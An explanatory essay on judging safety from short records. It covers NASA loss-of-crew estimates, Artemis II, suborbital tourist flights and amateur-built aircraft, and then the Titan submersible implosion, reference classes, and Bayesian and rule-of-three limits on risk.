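There have been too few missions to check the 1 in 270 figure against experience. SpaceX had completed 12 crewed missions in the programme, according to *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a 2026 summary by NASA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General. All 12 crews came home. But even if the true risk were 1 in 20 per mission, 12 safe missions in a row would be slightly more likely than not.

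NASA accepts far more risk for Moon landings than for missions to the space station. In *NASA's Management of the Human Landing System Contracts* (March 2026), the Inspector General gave a loss-of-crew threshold of 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for a whole landing mission. The difference leaves about 1 in 120 for the launch, the journey and the return. The report put a 210-day mission to the space station at 1 in 200, which is looser than the 1 in 270 in the certification requirements.

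The 1 in 30 figure is the most risk that NASA is prepared to accept, though some news coverage presented it as the Inspector General's estimate of the danger. New Space Economy reported that, by current estimates, SpaceX's lander meets the thresholds. However, the lander has never carried anyone, and the Shuttle's history suggests that such estimates tend to be several times too low. NASA has no means of rescuing astronauts stranded in space or on the Moon, according to NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*.

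The Inspector General's historical figures were 1 in 10 for Apollo and 1 in 70 for the Shuttle. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* reported the Shuttle figure as an actual rate, and it is close to the Shuttle's record of 1 in 68. The Apollo figure cannot be a record of deaths in flight, because all 11 crews that flew came home, though three astronauts died in a launch pad fire in 1967.

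### Why NASA gave no number for Artemis II

On 1 April 2026, NASA launched four astronauts on Artemis II, a flight around the Moon and back. Stahl (2026) pointed out in *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* that the rocket and its Orion capsule had flown together only once before, without a crew. At a briefing in March, reporters repeatedly asked how likely the crew was to die. Lori Glaze, a senior NASA official, and John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission's management team, both declined to give a number.

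In *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*, Wall (2026) reports why Honeycutt was reluctant. Honeycutt said one previous flight provided too little data, and he doubted that anyone understood what loss-of-crew figures mean. NASA's models rank micrometeoroids and orbital debris as the greatest danger to its crews, but he pointed out that the agency's last two disasters had other causes.

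This second argument is weaker than it sounds. Hamlin and colleagues put the Shuttle's risk of loss from micrometeoroids and debris at 1 in 277 per flight. A risk of that size, even if it is the largest in the calculation, leaves a 61% chance of no such loss in 135 flights over thirty years.

Honeycutt said that new rockets have succeeded on their first flight only about half the time, and that a programme that launches regularly might expect to fail 1 time in 50 by its second or third flight. He placed Artemis II between the two, partly because three and a half years had passed since the first flight. These are the chances that a mission does not go as planned, which is much more common than the death of a crew. Unlike the Shuttle, Orion has an escape system to pull the capsule away from a failing rocket.

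NASA used to be more open. It published such estimates in the Shuttle era, and before the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, it put the chance of losing Orion at 1 in 125, according to Wattles in *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch*. If that estimate was too low by the same factor of five that Benjamin and colleagues found for the Shuttle in 1986, the real risk was 1 in 25.

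The best case for publishing risk estimates comes from within NASA. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (Jones, 2021) recounts that an assessment during Apollo put the chance of success below 5%. NASA's Administrator feared that the numbers would do irreparable harm and ended the work. Shuttle designers then chose a craft with no means of escape and put the crew beside the rockets instead of above them, without calculating how these choices affected the risk. Jones blames the decision to end risk analysis for the deaths that followed.

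That may claim too much, since the designers were also trying to cut costs and carry more. The Apollo programme also did far better than its assessment implied, with six successful landings in seven attempts, so Honeycutt had reason to distrust an early number. But the trouble in the 1960s was that NASA stopped calculating the risk, whereas in 2026 it had calculated the risk but did not publish it. It could have given a wide range, along with the Shuttle's history of underestimates. Instead, the public had only "not 1 in 2" and "not 1 in 50", which referred to the mission's success, not the crew's survival.

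The four astronauts came home safely, but that is weak evidence of how large the risk was. Suppose someone thought before launch that the chance of losing the crew was equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. A safe return had a 90% chance in the first case and a 99% chance in the second, so it should lower that person's confidence in the 1 in 10 figure only from 50% to 48%.

The events of a flight are more informative than its safe ending. On Artemis I, chunks of Orion's heat shield broke off during re-entry. Engineers concluded that gas had built up inside the material until it cracked, and they planned a steeper return for Artemis II to avoid the heating that caused this. After that flight, NASA (2026) examined the shield and confirmed that it had performed as expected. This is good evidence about the heat shield, but there were other dangers. *Cabin leak suspected* (Dobrijevic, 2026)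 reports, from the astronaut Victor Glover's account, that the crew received a warning of a suspected cabin leak 15 minutes before a crucial engine burn.

Little of this evidence applies to a Moon landing. NASA's independent safety panel listed what the first landing mission would have to do for the first time, including using a new lander, refuelling it in space and wearing new spacesuits. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III* reported the panel's view that attempting so many firsts in one mission raises the risk. NASA has since turned Artemis III into a test in Earth orbit and moved the landing to Artemis IV. In October the panel was preparing to ask NASA to re-examine the plans for that mission too, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026).

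### Suborbital tourist flights

A suborbital craft climbs to the edge of space and falls back within minutes, without going into orbit. It needs far less speed than an orbital craft, so it burns less fuel on the way up and has to withstand less heat on the way down. Suborbital craft still have short flight records.

| Craft | Period | Crewed flights under rocket power | Fatal flights |
|---|---|---|---|
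| X-15, a US research aircraft | 1959–1968 | 199 | 1 |
| SpaceShipTwo (Virgin Galactic) | 2013–2024 | 19 | 1 |
| New Shepard (Blue Origin) | July 2021–January 2026 | 17 | 0 |

The X-15 count includes a few flights on which the engine did not light, and the SpaceShipTwo count leaves out one on which the engine cut out immediately. No paying passenger has died on either tourist craft. SpaceShipTwo has had one fatal flight in 19, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its rate of fatal flights of about 1 in 4 to 1 in 750. Its record is therefore compatible with a very dangerous craft or with one safer than the Shuttle ever was.

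The first SpaceShipTwo built broke up during a test on 31 October 2014, its fourth powered flight. A carrier aircraft released it at altitude, and its rocket ignited. Its tail could swing upwards to slow the craft during descent. The co-pilot, Michael Alsbury, was supposed to unlock the tail at 1.4 times the speed of sound, but he unlocked it at about 0.8 times. Aerodynamic forces then pushed the tail up and tore the craft apart. Alsbury died, while the pilot, Peter Siebold, fell clear and came down by parachute.

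The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the builder, Scaled Composites, for failing to consider that one human error could destroy the craft. The company's engineers had analysed what would happen if the tail mechanism failed, but assumed that pilots would operate it correctly. A risk calculation would therefore have omitted the cause of the crash, as the early Shuttle assessments omitted foam. Virgin Galactic later added a device that stops pilots from unlocking the tail too early, and the second craft flew until 2024 without a death.

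New Shepard's capsule has an escape motor to carry passengers away from a failing booster. In September 2022 the booster failed about a minute into a flight that carried only experiments. The escape motor fired, and the capsule landed under parachutes. Passengers would probably have survived. SpaceShipTwo had no such system, so the same kind of engine failure could have been much worse.

### Amateur-built aircraft

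In the United States, people who build their own aircraft from kits or plans can fly them on an experimental certificate, without proving that the design meets the standards for factory-built aircraft. An NTSB study, *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012), found that such aircraft made up nearly 10% of the US general aviation fleet in 2011 but had about 15% of its accidents and 21% of its fatal ones. That is more than twice as many fatal accidents per aircraft as the rest of the fleet. Amateur-built aircraft tend to fly fewer hours, so the gap per hour is wider.

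The danger is greatest on an aircraft's first flight. About 10 of the roughly 100 accidents to newly built aircraft that year happened on first flights. If builders finished about 1,000 aircraft that year, which is a rough assumption, about 1 in 100 first flights had an accident. About a quarter of all accidents in amateur-built aircraft were fatal. If the same share applied to first flights, about 1 in 400 had a fatal accident, hundreds of times the rate for an ordinary one-hour private flight.

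A new aircraft may have a badly adjusted engine or a blocked fuel line, and nobody knows exactly how it will behave at low speed. But among amateur-built aircraft that had changed hands, about a tenth of the accidents happened on the new owner's first flight. These aircraft had flown before, often for years, so much of the danger must have come from the pilots' unfamiliarity with them.

US rules keep passengers off the riskiest flights. A new amateur-built aircraft must usually complete 25 to 40 hours of test flights before it may carry passengers, and until then only people needed for the tests may be aboard.

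## Deep-diving submersibles and the choice of comparison

A submersible is a small crewed craft that dives from a support ship. On 18 June 2023 a submersible called Titan imploded on its way down to the wreck of the Titanic, which lies about 3,800 metres deep in the North Atlantic. All five people aboard died, including three who had paid for the trip. OceanGate, an American company, had designed, built and operated Titan without any outside body certifying it.

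Anyone estimating the risk that morning could have used the record of the submersible industry, which had gone almost fifty years without a death. They could also have used OceanGate's own record with carbon fibre, where scale models had collapsed too early and the first full-size hull had cracked. The two records suggest risks that differ by a factor of thousands, so the estimate depended mostly on which one they used.

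### Almost fifty years without a death

William Kohnen, a longtime submersible builder who chairs the Marine Technology Society's submarine committee, described the industry's record in *TAKE 5*, an interview in the magazine ON&T, a few months after the accident. He said that submersibles make 30,000 to 50,000 dives a year, ten times as many as five decades ago, and that nobody had died in one since the mid-1970s. If the number of dives grew steadily, the total is roughly a million. The range is so wide that it looks like an estimate, and Kohnen has an interest in the industry's reputation. But even about 100,000 dives without a death would be a good record.

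The ocean scientist Jon Copley, in The Conversation, lists three fatal accidents before the loss of Titan, all in shallow water. In 1970 a sunken powerboat broke free of its lifting line and hit Nekton Beta, which sprang a leak, and one occupant drowned. In 1973 Johnson Sea Link became entangled in a shipwreck at 110 metres, and two of the four people aboard died of carbon dioxide poisoning before anyone could recover it. In 1974 fumes from an electrical fire overcame the occupants of a Japanese diving bell at about 10 metres. Water pressure did not crush any of these craft, and no submersible had imploded in the deep ocean before Titan.

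By Copley's count, at least 16 submersibles had repeatedly taken people deeper than the Titanic since 1954. France's Nautile dived to the wreck 47 times, the privately owned Limiting Factor went five times, and Russia's two Mir craft went more often than any other. Together they made at least 100 dives to the Titanic without a death. Elsewhere, America's Alvin has made more than 5,000 dives and Japan's Shinkai 6500 more than 1,500, though many were shallower. Paying tourists had been visiting the wreck in the Mirs since 1998, before OceanGate offered such trips.

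The industry's record has worsened since. In March 2025 the tourist submarine Sindbad sank off Hurghada, Egypt, with 45 tourists and five crew aboard, killing six Russian tourists. Survivors said it began to sink while passengers were still boarding (Tabikha, 2025). Egypt's Maritime Safety Authority found that negligent maintenance had let water leak in during preparations for the dive. A court sentenced the captain to two years in prison and the maintenance manager to six months (Egypt Independent, *Prison sentences issued after fatal Red Sea submarine sinking*).

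Sindbad had not started its dive, but its sinking would count under Boeing's rule for aircraft, which includes accidents from the moment of boarding. Including it gives the industry two fatal accidents in about a million dives since the mid-1970s, or about 1 in 500,000. The sinking is evidence about maintenance, but it is almost no evidence about deep hulls. According to The Maritime Executive's *Six Killed in Tourist Submarine Sinking off Egypt*, the operator's submarines usually went down about 80 feet (24 metres). The water pressure at that depth is less than 1% of the pressure at the Titanic.

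### What "88 dives" means

OceanGate numbered Titan's dives in a single sequence that covered two different hulls. The last was dive 88, but the hull that failed had not made all 87 earlier dives. The figures below combine the NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) with the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Submersible implosion and loss of life* (June 2026).

| | First hull | Second hull |
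|---|---|---|
| Period of diving | February 2018 to August 2019 | April 2021 to June 2023 |
| OceanGate's dive numbers | 1–49 | 50–88 |
| Times in the water | 50 | 39 |
| With people aboard | 35 or 36 | 38 |
| Deepest with people aboard | 3,939 m | 3,840 m |
| Dives that reached the Titanic | 0 | 13 |

OceanGate used 49 whole numbers for the first hull's 50 outings because it called one dive 45 and the next 45.1. The two agencies differ by one on how many of the early harbour tests had someone aboard. Their counts for the second hull agree, excluding an uncrewed drill in May 2023, since the Canadian list covers only dives with people aboard. The US Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation, which reported in August 2025, also numbers the last dive 88, but it gives Titan's last recorded depth as 3,346 metres, while the NTSB gives 3,363.

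Many of these dives were tests in a harbour or just below the surface. Of the second hull's 38 dives before the accident, 16 went no deeper than 30 metres and only 15 went below 2,900 metres. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada describes the fatal dive as the hull's 14th to the Titanic, a count that leaves out two attempts abandoned at 1,380 and 3,500 metres.

*Titanic failure*, a Jerusalem Post article published after the accident, gave Titan a "success rate of 14%" in its headline. The figure is close to 13 divided by 88, so it probably counts every dive that did not reach the Titanic as a failure, including tests in three metres of water. For the second hull, the share of dives that reached the wreck is very different from the share that came back safely.

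| Second hull, including the last dive | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All outings that reached the wreck | 13 of 39 | 33% |
| Dives meant to reach that depth that did so | 13 of 16 | 81% |
| Dives with people aboard that returned safely | 37 of 38 | 97% |
| Dives below 2,900 m that returned safely | 15 of 16 | 94% |

A low share of completed dives can even be a sign of caution, because a pilot who turns back at the first fault completes fewer of them. A submersible can also have a high share of safe returns despite frequent problems. In June 2021 Titan's front dome fell off during recovery with five people inside, because OceanGate had been fastening it with four bolts instead of 18 to save time. A year later the batteries died at the end of a dive, and the occupants spent the night sealed inside at the surface. Two weeks after that, Titan collided with the bow of the Titanic. OceanGate's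 data show problems on nine of the 13 dives that reached the wreck, and all nine count as safe returns.

### Why a base rate needs a reference class

Titan's last dive was a dive in a submersible, a dive to the Titanic, a dive in a carbon-fibre hull, and a dive by a company whose previous hull had cracked. Each description puts it in a different reference class, the set of past trips used to calculate a base rate, and each class has its own frequency of deaths. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between them the reference class problem.

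Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, recommended estimating a probability from the narrowest class of cases that has reliable statistics. Narrowing the class makes the past trips in it more like the one in question, but it also leaves fewer of them, which makes the statistics less reliable. No earlier dive matches a full description of Titan's last one.

Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that choosing a comparison class is a problem even for people who don't define probability as a frequency. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief must also decide which facts the belief should take into account. Hájek concluded that probabilities are fundamentally conditional, so a chance is always the chance of one thing given another. On this view, the chance of dying given a submersible dive is a different quantity from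 the chance of dying given a dive in OceanGate's carbon-fibre hull, so the first can be low while the second is high. A passenger still needs one number to act on, and should use the chance of death given everything relevant they know.

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, recommends forecasting from how similar cases turned out (the outside view) rather than only from the details of a plan (the inside view). Kahneman had once joined a team that expected to write a school curriculum in about two years and took eight. One member knew that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years, but he had not thought of them when making his own forecast.

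The outside view, which estimates risk from the record of similar cases, is usually the better guide, and OceanGate sorely needed one for its engineering forecasts. But anyone using it must still decide which cases are similar. A passenger who judged the risk by the record of the whole submersible industry would have been using an outside view and would have been badly misled.

### Submersibles in general and deep ones in particular

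Most of the million or so dives since the mid-1970s were nothing like Titan's. Of the 161 submersibles active in 2023, only 12 could go deeper than 1,000 metres, according to Marine Technology Society data in the NTSB report. Shallow craft can also dive far more often. Tourist trips in Sindbad took 40 minutes, while a dive to the Titanic took most of a day. A tourist submarine making eight trips a day for 250 days a year would make 2,000 dives, so 15 to 25 such submarines could account for Kohnen's entire annual total.

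Other deep submersibles are a closer match for Titan because they have to survive the same pressure and can become trapped in the same wreck. The NTSB lists nine that could dive to 4,000 metres, while Copley's article in The Conversation lists seven, apparently because it leaves out two Russian navy craft. All nine were either classed, which means that an independent classification society had checked them against its rules, or built and run to a military standard. Each of Copley's seven holds two or three people in a metal sphere, which spreads the pressure evenly, whereas Titan held five in a carbon-fibre tube with a titanium dome at each end.

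Titan was the only unclassed submersible that could reach the wreck, so there were no others to compare it with at that depth. Amateurs have built unclassed submersibles for shallower water, but the Marine Technology Society's data leave out home-built craft, and calculating a death rate would require a count of their dives. OceanGate's years of safe diving before Titan don't provide a comparison either, because the company used two submersibles whose hulls came from other builders and had been checked by a classification society. Antipodes was classed, and OceanGate made Cyclops I by stripping down a classed craft and keeping its steel hull.

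First-of-a-kind hulls have a better record than one might expect. Among the pioneers, the French FNRS-3 reached 4,050 metres in 1954 and Trieste reached 10,916 metres in 1960. Aluminaut, built in the 1960s to reach 4,500 metres, had a tubular aluminium hull with room for seven, which suggests a tubular hull can work. But successful pioneers are more likely to be remembered than failed ones, and all three of these hulls were made of metal.

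The nearest precedent for Titan's hull was a prototype the US Navy built in 1988. It also had a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium rings and end caps, and it could work at 6,096 metres, but the Navy did not intend it to carry people. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada knows of no carbon-fibre hull other than Titan's that has taken people into the deep ocean.

### OceanGate's scale models

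OceanGate originally wanted a hull that could make 10,000 dives to 6,000 metres with a safety factor of 2.25, meaning that the hull should fail only at 2.25 times its working depth. The company was willing to accept 1,000 dives to 3,000 metres with a factor of 1.5, which implies failure no shallower than 4,500 metres. A contractor's analysis in 2015 predicted that the hull's cylinder would hold to about 13,200 metres.

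The company then tested one-third-scale models in a pressure tank. If a model has exactly the same proportions and material as the full-size hull, its walls bear the same stress at a given depth, so the depth at which it fails applies directly to the full-size hull. The Canadian investigators give these results.

| Test | Model | Depth at failure |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Carbon-fibre domes | about 3,000 m |
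| February 2016 | Aluminium end plates | 4,200 m |
| March 2016 | Carbon-fibre domes | 2,754 m |
| July 2016 | Aluminium end plates | 4,465 m |
| July–August 2020 | First model of the new design | 3,000 m |
| July–August 2020 | Second model of the new design | 3,300 m |

The NTSB gives different figures for 2020. It reports that one model imploded at 2,800 metres and that OceanGate stopped testing the other at 2,500 metres, when sensors showed it was about to fail. On either account, neither model could have survived at the depth of the Titanic.

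Engineers often load a test piece until it fails to find its limit, so a model breaking in a tank is not in itself bad news. OceanGate clearly did not plan for the first failure to come when it did. It told stakeholders that a dome had failed well short of its design depth and that the strain gauges had given no warning. It also stopped a test in 2020, which suggests that it did not mean to destroy that model. The purpose of the two tests with aluminium plates is less clear. The plates replaced the weak domes, so OceanGate may have wanted to load the cylinder until it failed.

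Even the strongest hull model failed just short of 4,500 metres, the minimum OceanGate had said it would accept. The company later lowered its safety factor to 1.25, which would require a hull to hold to about 4,750 metres for dives to the Titanic. No model held to that depth either.

The tests also showed that OceanGate's predictions were too high. The cylinder that was predicted to hold to 13,200 metres failed at about a third of that depth. For the new design in 2020, analysis predicted about 7,500 metres, and the test models failed at less than half of that. These results were good reason to divide any further prediction for this kind of hull by two or three.

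### The first hull

OceanGate tested its first full-size hull in Washington state and the Bahamas. Only 13 of its dives went below 100 metres, and at least three of those stopped short of 1,000 metres. On several dives in 2019, people aboard heard cracking sounds. After a dive that spring, OceanGate found one crack in the cylinder, then three on closer inspection, along with places where the layers of carbon fibre had separated. In October, a tank test to a simulated 4,000 metres damaged the hull further, and it never dived again.

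The choice of what to count can mislead as much as the choice of class. The rest of the industry is measured by deaths, and OceanGate's carbon-fibre hulls had none in more than seventy crewed dives before June 2023. The first hull therefore had a perfect record by that measure, even though it was the only one OceanGate had built at the time and it became unfit for use after about 1% of the dives that the company had been willing to accept as its lifetime.

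OceanGate's first hull became unfit after at most ten dives below 1,000 metres, which suggests damage of that kind roughly once in ten deep dives. If the company could catch nine in ten such cases before they killed anyone, the remaining risk would be about 1 in 100 per deep dive. A single cracked hull is very weak evidence, and the true figure could easily have been several times higher or lower, but it would have to be thousands of times lower to match the industry's record.

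OceanGate had grounds to say that the failed 2020 models were a poor guide to whether its second hull would survive its first deep dive. The builder made the second hull in five layers and cured them one at a time to avoid the wrinkles that had weakened the models. The hull also passed four tank tests in early 2021, including one to 4,200 metres that the models could not have survived.

OceanGate knew little about how its own hulls would hold up. The builder had recommended a new method for making the second hull and had to pay for it, because OceanGate at first refused the extra cost. OceanGate never tested a model made that way, so it did not know at what depth or after how many dives such a hull would fail. The finished cylinder still had wrinkles and voids, and workers had ground some of the wrinkles flat. The only evidence of how long such a structure might last was the first hull, which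 had lasted a matter of months.

### Why the good record did not transfer

A low death rate for one craft applies to another only if the second shares whatever made the first safe. Classed submersibles faced the same deep-sea hazards as Titan, but they had metal hulls of a well-understood shape, and someone outside the company had checked the design and watched the tests. The Marine Board of Investigation also credits established deep-sea protocols with helping to produce the industry's strong record, and found that OceanGate operated completely outside them. That record therefore could not show that Titan was safe, just as airline statistics could not show that a home-built aircraft is safe on its first flight.

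The classed craft's record still gives a reasonable lower limit on Titan's risk from the hazards common to both, such as entanglement and failures of batteries, ballast or life support. For the hull, the only close comparison was OceanGate's own experience. The two risks can be added together. If the other hazards carried a risk of 1 in 10,000 per dive and the hull 1 in 100, the total would be about 1 in 99, and eliminating the other hazards entirely would barely lower it.

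The people who knew the submersible industry's record best did not think it covered Titan, and had said so five years before the accident. The timing matters because an industry that disowns each craft only after it fails will always have a clean record. Kohnen said in 2023 that Titan was "not representative of the broader submersible industry", but he had already written a letter to OceanGate in 2018 on behalf of dozens of people in the field. It objected to the company's experimental approach and urged it to test a prototype in front of a classification society. Kohnen recalls sending the letter, while both the American and Canadian investigators found that the committee never formally sent it but that OceanGate's chief executive knew what it said.

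Passengers could see this without the test results. According to The Jerusalem Post, OceanGate's waiver stated that no regulator had approved Titan and that its materials were not widely used in crewed submersibles. Although passengers could not calculate the risk from the waiver, it gave them enough information to reject Titan's record of dives without a death as reassurance.

### What to do when there is no close class

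Every new kind of craft lacks a close comparison, as OceanGate could fairly point out. Nobody had a base rate for Trieste, and if that had ruled out the dive, people would never have reached the deepest part of the ocean. This is a good reason to let informed test pilots take risks, but not to apply the record of older craft to a new one or to carry passengers before the new craft has a record of its own.

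A builder can create such a record without risking anyone. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, builders using a novel material normally put full-scale models through hundreds or possibly thousands of pressure cycles, in a tank or on dives with nobody aboard. OceanGate's four tank tests of the second hull took about nine hours each. At that pace, 100 cycles would have taken a little over five weeks of continuous testing, and 1,000 about a year. Such testing is expensive, especially if the hull fails and the company has to build another. But the hull that carried passengers failed after fewer than twenty deep dives and tank tests combined, so a hundred cycles on an identical hull would probably have exposed the problem.

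Carbon-fibre hulls built from the same drawings may not be identical, because hand finishing and hidden voids can make them differ. The Canadian laboratory analysed strength tests on offcuts from the second cylinder. Based on the strongest sample, the hull should have survived, but based on the weakest, it could have used up more than 82% of its fatigue life before the last dive. When samples from a single hull vary this much, a builder needs to test several hulls and also inspect the one that will carry people.

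Designers can also avoid unnecessary novelty. OceanGate chose carbon fibre because it is light, which makes a craft cheaper to transport and launch, and a tube because it holds more people. Both choices had a purpose, though each made Titan less like the craft with a good record. The window in the front dome is harder to defend. OceanGate asked for an unusual shape, which the manufacturer would certify only to a fraction of the Titanic's depth. The manufacturer suggested ordering a second window, of standard shape and certified to 4,000 metres, but OceanGate declined because of the cost.

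## What a run of safe trips can show

Titan's second hull carried people to the Titanic and back safely 13 times before its last dive. A short calculation shows which levels of risk those 13 dives rule out.

### The highest risk a clean record allows

Suppose every trip carries the same risk *p* and the trips are independent. The chance that *n* trips in a row all end safely is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would have given the observed run less than a 5% chance. The highest value they keep is the one for which

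(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper limit:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For Titan's 13 dives, 0.05^(1/13) is 0.794, so the limit is 20.6%, or about 1 in 5. When the risk is small, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the harms of medical treatments, recommends it for samples above 30. With only 13 dives it gives 23%, which is a little too high.

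| Record without a death | Safe trips | Upper limit on risk per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Titan's second hull, dives to the Titanic | 13 | 20.6% (1 in 5) |
| Space Shuttle before Challenger | 24 | 11.7% (1 in 9) |
| Titan's second hull, all crewed dives | 37 | 7.8% (1 in 13) |
| Other submersibles, dives to the Titanic | about 100 | 3.0% (1 in 34) |
| Submersible industry, mid-1970s to June 2023 | about 1 million | 0.0003% (1 in 330,000) |

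Counting all of Titan's crewed dives makes the limit look better, but many of them went only a few metres down and put little load on the hull. The industry's limit would be 1 in 33,000 if there had been only 100,000 dives. Whichever count is used, the industry's limit applies only to craft like those that made the dives.

The upper limit of 1 in 5 means that a craft with a higher risk than that would have had less than a 5% chance of making Titan's 13 safe dives. It doesn't mean that Titan's risk was 1 in 5, or that there was a 95% chance of the risk being lower. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives a version of the formula for other levels of confidence, in which 0.05 can be replaced with any other probability. With 0.5, the limit for 13 dives is 5.2%, so a craft that killed its occupants on 1 dive in 20 would have had about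 an even chance of matching Titan's record.

### How many safe trips are enough

The same equation gives the number of safe trips needed to rule out a given risk. The number is 299 for a risk of 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million for 1 in a million.

OceanGate made its 13 dives to the Titanic in two summers. At that pace it would have needed 46 years to reach 299 dives. Kohnen estimates that the world's submersibles make 30,000 to 50,000 dives a year, so they would need 60 to 100 years to reach 3 million dives, while airlines make 3 million flights in four weeks.

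Engineers use runs without failure to test products. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes the method as well established and notes that short runs are common where each trial is very expensive. But a short run can rule out only a high risk, and a long one will sometimes reject a good product. For example, a craft with a true risk of 1 in 1,000 per trip has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trips, even though it is ten times safer than the test requires.

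What a run of safe trips shows also depends on what happens after a failure. A craft with a 1 in 100 risk of failure per trip has about a 5% chance of completing 299 trips without one. If its builder may restart the count after every failure without fixing anything, the chance of completing such a run at least once in ten attempts is about 40%.

Passengers face a similar problem when they choose an operator. If 100 new operators each run craft with a 1 in 20 chance of disaster per trip, about 51 will still have a perfect record to advertise after 13 trips each. The other 49 will have had a disaster and probably closed.

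### From a limit to a probability

A passenger wants to know the chance of dying on the next dive. Bayes' rule provides this, unlike the upper limit, but it needs a prior, which sets out how plausible each level of risk was before the first trip. The rule multiplies the plausibility of each level by the chance of the observed record at that level, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

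The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace started by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After *n* trips without a failure, the chance of failure on the next one is then

1 / (*n* + 2)

After 13 safe dives, Laplace's prior gives a failure probability of 1 in 15, or 6.7%. It has the same effect as having already seen one success and one failure. Harold Jeffreys, a twentieth-century geophysicist and statistician, proposed a prior equivalent to half a success and half a failure. He wanted a rule that would give the same answer whether people expressed risk as a probability, as odds or in some other way. After the same 13 dives, his prior gives 0.5/14, or 1 in 28.

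After the Shuttle's first 24 safe flights, Laplace's rule gives a failure risk of 1 in 26 per flight, and Jeffreys' prior gives 1 in 50. Both are far closer to the Shuttle's final record of 1 in 68 than the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was, but both are lower than Hamlin's later estimate of about 1 in 10 for those flights.

These priors suit someone who knows nothing about the craft. Both give a 1 in 2 chance of disaster on the first trip, which is absurdly high for an airliner and too high even for Titan. Laplace's prior also gives only a one-in-a-million chance that the risk is below one in a million, so it practically rules out the level of safety that airlines have achieved.

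Someone who has a base rate should start from that instead. With a prior equivalent to one loss in 100 dives, 13 safe dives lower the estimated risk per dive from 1 in 100 to 1 in 113. With a prior equivalent to one loss in a million dives, they lower it from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,013. The dives barely change either estimate, and they are weak evidence about which prior was right, because a craft with either level of risk would probably have survived them.

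| Risk per trip | Chance of 13 safe trips | Chance of 24 | Chance of 299 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.25 | 0.08 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.51 | 0.29 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 1 in a million | almost 1 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

If a passenger starts out thinking a craft is equally likely to have a 1 in 100 or a one in a million risk of death per dive, 13 safe dives should lower the probability of the higher risk only from 50% to 47%. The chance of dying on the next dive falls from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 214. The estimate depends almost entirely on the prior, so the choice of reference class matters far more than a short record.

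People can disagree about the prior, and a company selling tickets has a reason to prefer an optimistic one. Salako and Muhammad (2025) address this problem for safety-critical software in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. They consider a collection of priors and work out the most pessimistic answer any of them gives.

Suppose an assessor can justify 90% confidence that a submersible's risk of disaster is no more than one in a million per dive, but can say nothing about the other 10%. In the worst case, there is a 10% chance that the craft is certain to fail, so the risk on the first dive could be 1 in 10. The worst-case risk falls to about 1 in 340 after 13 safe dives and 1 in 7,600 after 299. Safe dives reduce it greatly by ruling out craft that fail almost at once, but even after 299 of them the risk could still be about 130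 times the one-in-a-million target.

### When one trip is more dangerous than the last

All of this assumes that the trips are independent and carry the same risk. If every dive is in calm water, in summer and with the same pilot, the dives may all succeed because of conditions that the next dive won't share. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines this problem for software and concludes that an assessor needs further evidence to rule out pessimistic explanations for a run without failures.

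According to the Rogers Commission, Challenger's last launch was 15 °F (about 8 °C) colder than any shuttle launch before it. The cold stiffened the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the solid rockets. The shuttle's 24 earlier flights were poor evidence of how the seals would behave in that cold.

Wear-out weakens the argument more, because each safe trip also wears down the craft. If a hull has a 1 in 1,000 risk of failing on its first dive, and that risk rises by half with every dive after that, it has a 67% chance of surviving 13 dives. If it does, it has a 1 in 5 chance of failing on the 14th. A hull with a constant risk of about 3% per dive is about as likely to survive the first 13. After 13 safe dives, the two hulls would have identical records, but the first would be about six times as likely to fail on the next dive.

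The Transportation Safety Board of Canada concluded that the cylinder of Titan's hull likely failed progressively, with damage building up on each dive. Its laboratory cut 18 samples from an end piece trimmed off the cylinder during construction and used them to calculate safety factors. The factor was 3.05 along the length of the cylinder, above the 1.25 that OceanGate required. It was only 1.11 around the circumference, because some of the carbon-fibre layers were wavy instead of smoothly curved.

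An 11% margin can be enough for one dive but too little for many. The laboratory suggested this may be why the hull passed four tank tests and made a series of successful dives before it imploded.

The laboratory also estimated how much of its fatigue life the hull had used before the last dive. It added up the small amount of damage from each loading, which increases with stress. A perfect cylinder would have used less than 0.00001% of its life over the 24 dives and tank tests in the analysis. A hull as weak as the weakest sample, which came from another end piece, would have used 82% or more. That is about 3.4% per loading, so such a hull would have had only about five loadings left.

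These figures assume that the end pieces were typical of the rest of the cylinder. Even with the weakest sample, the total stayed below 100%, so the calculated fatigue does not fully explain the implosion. Other damage may explain the rest.

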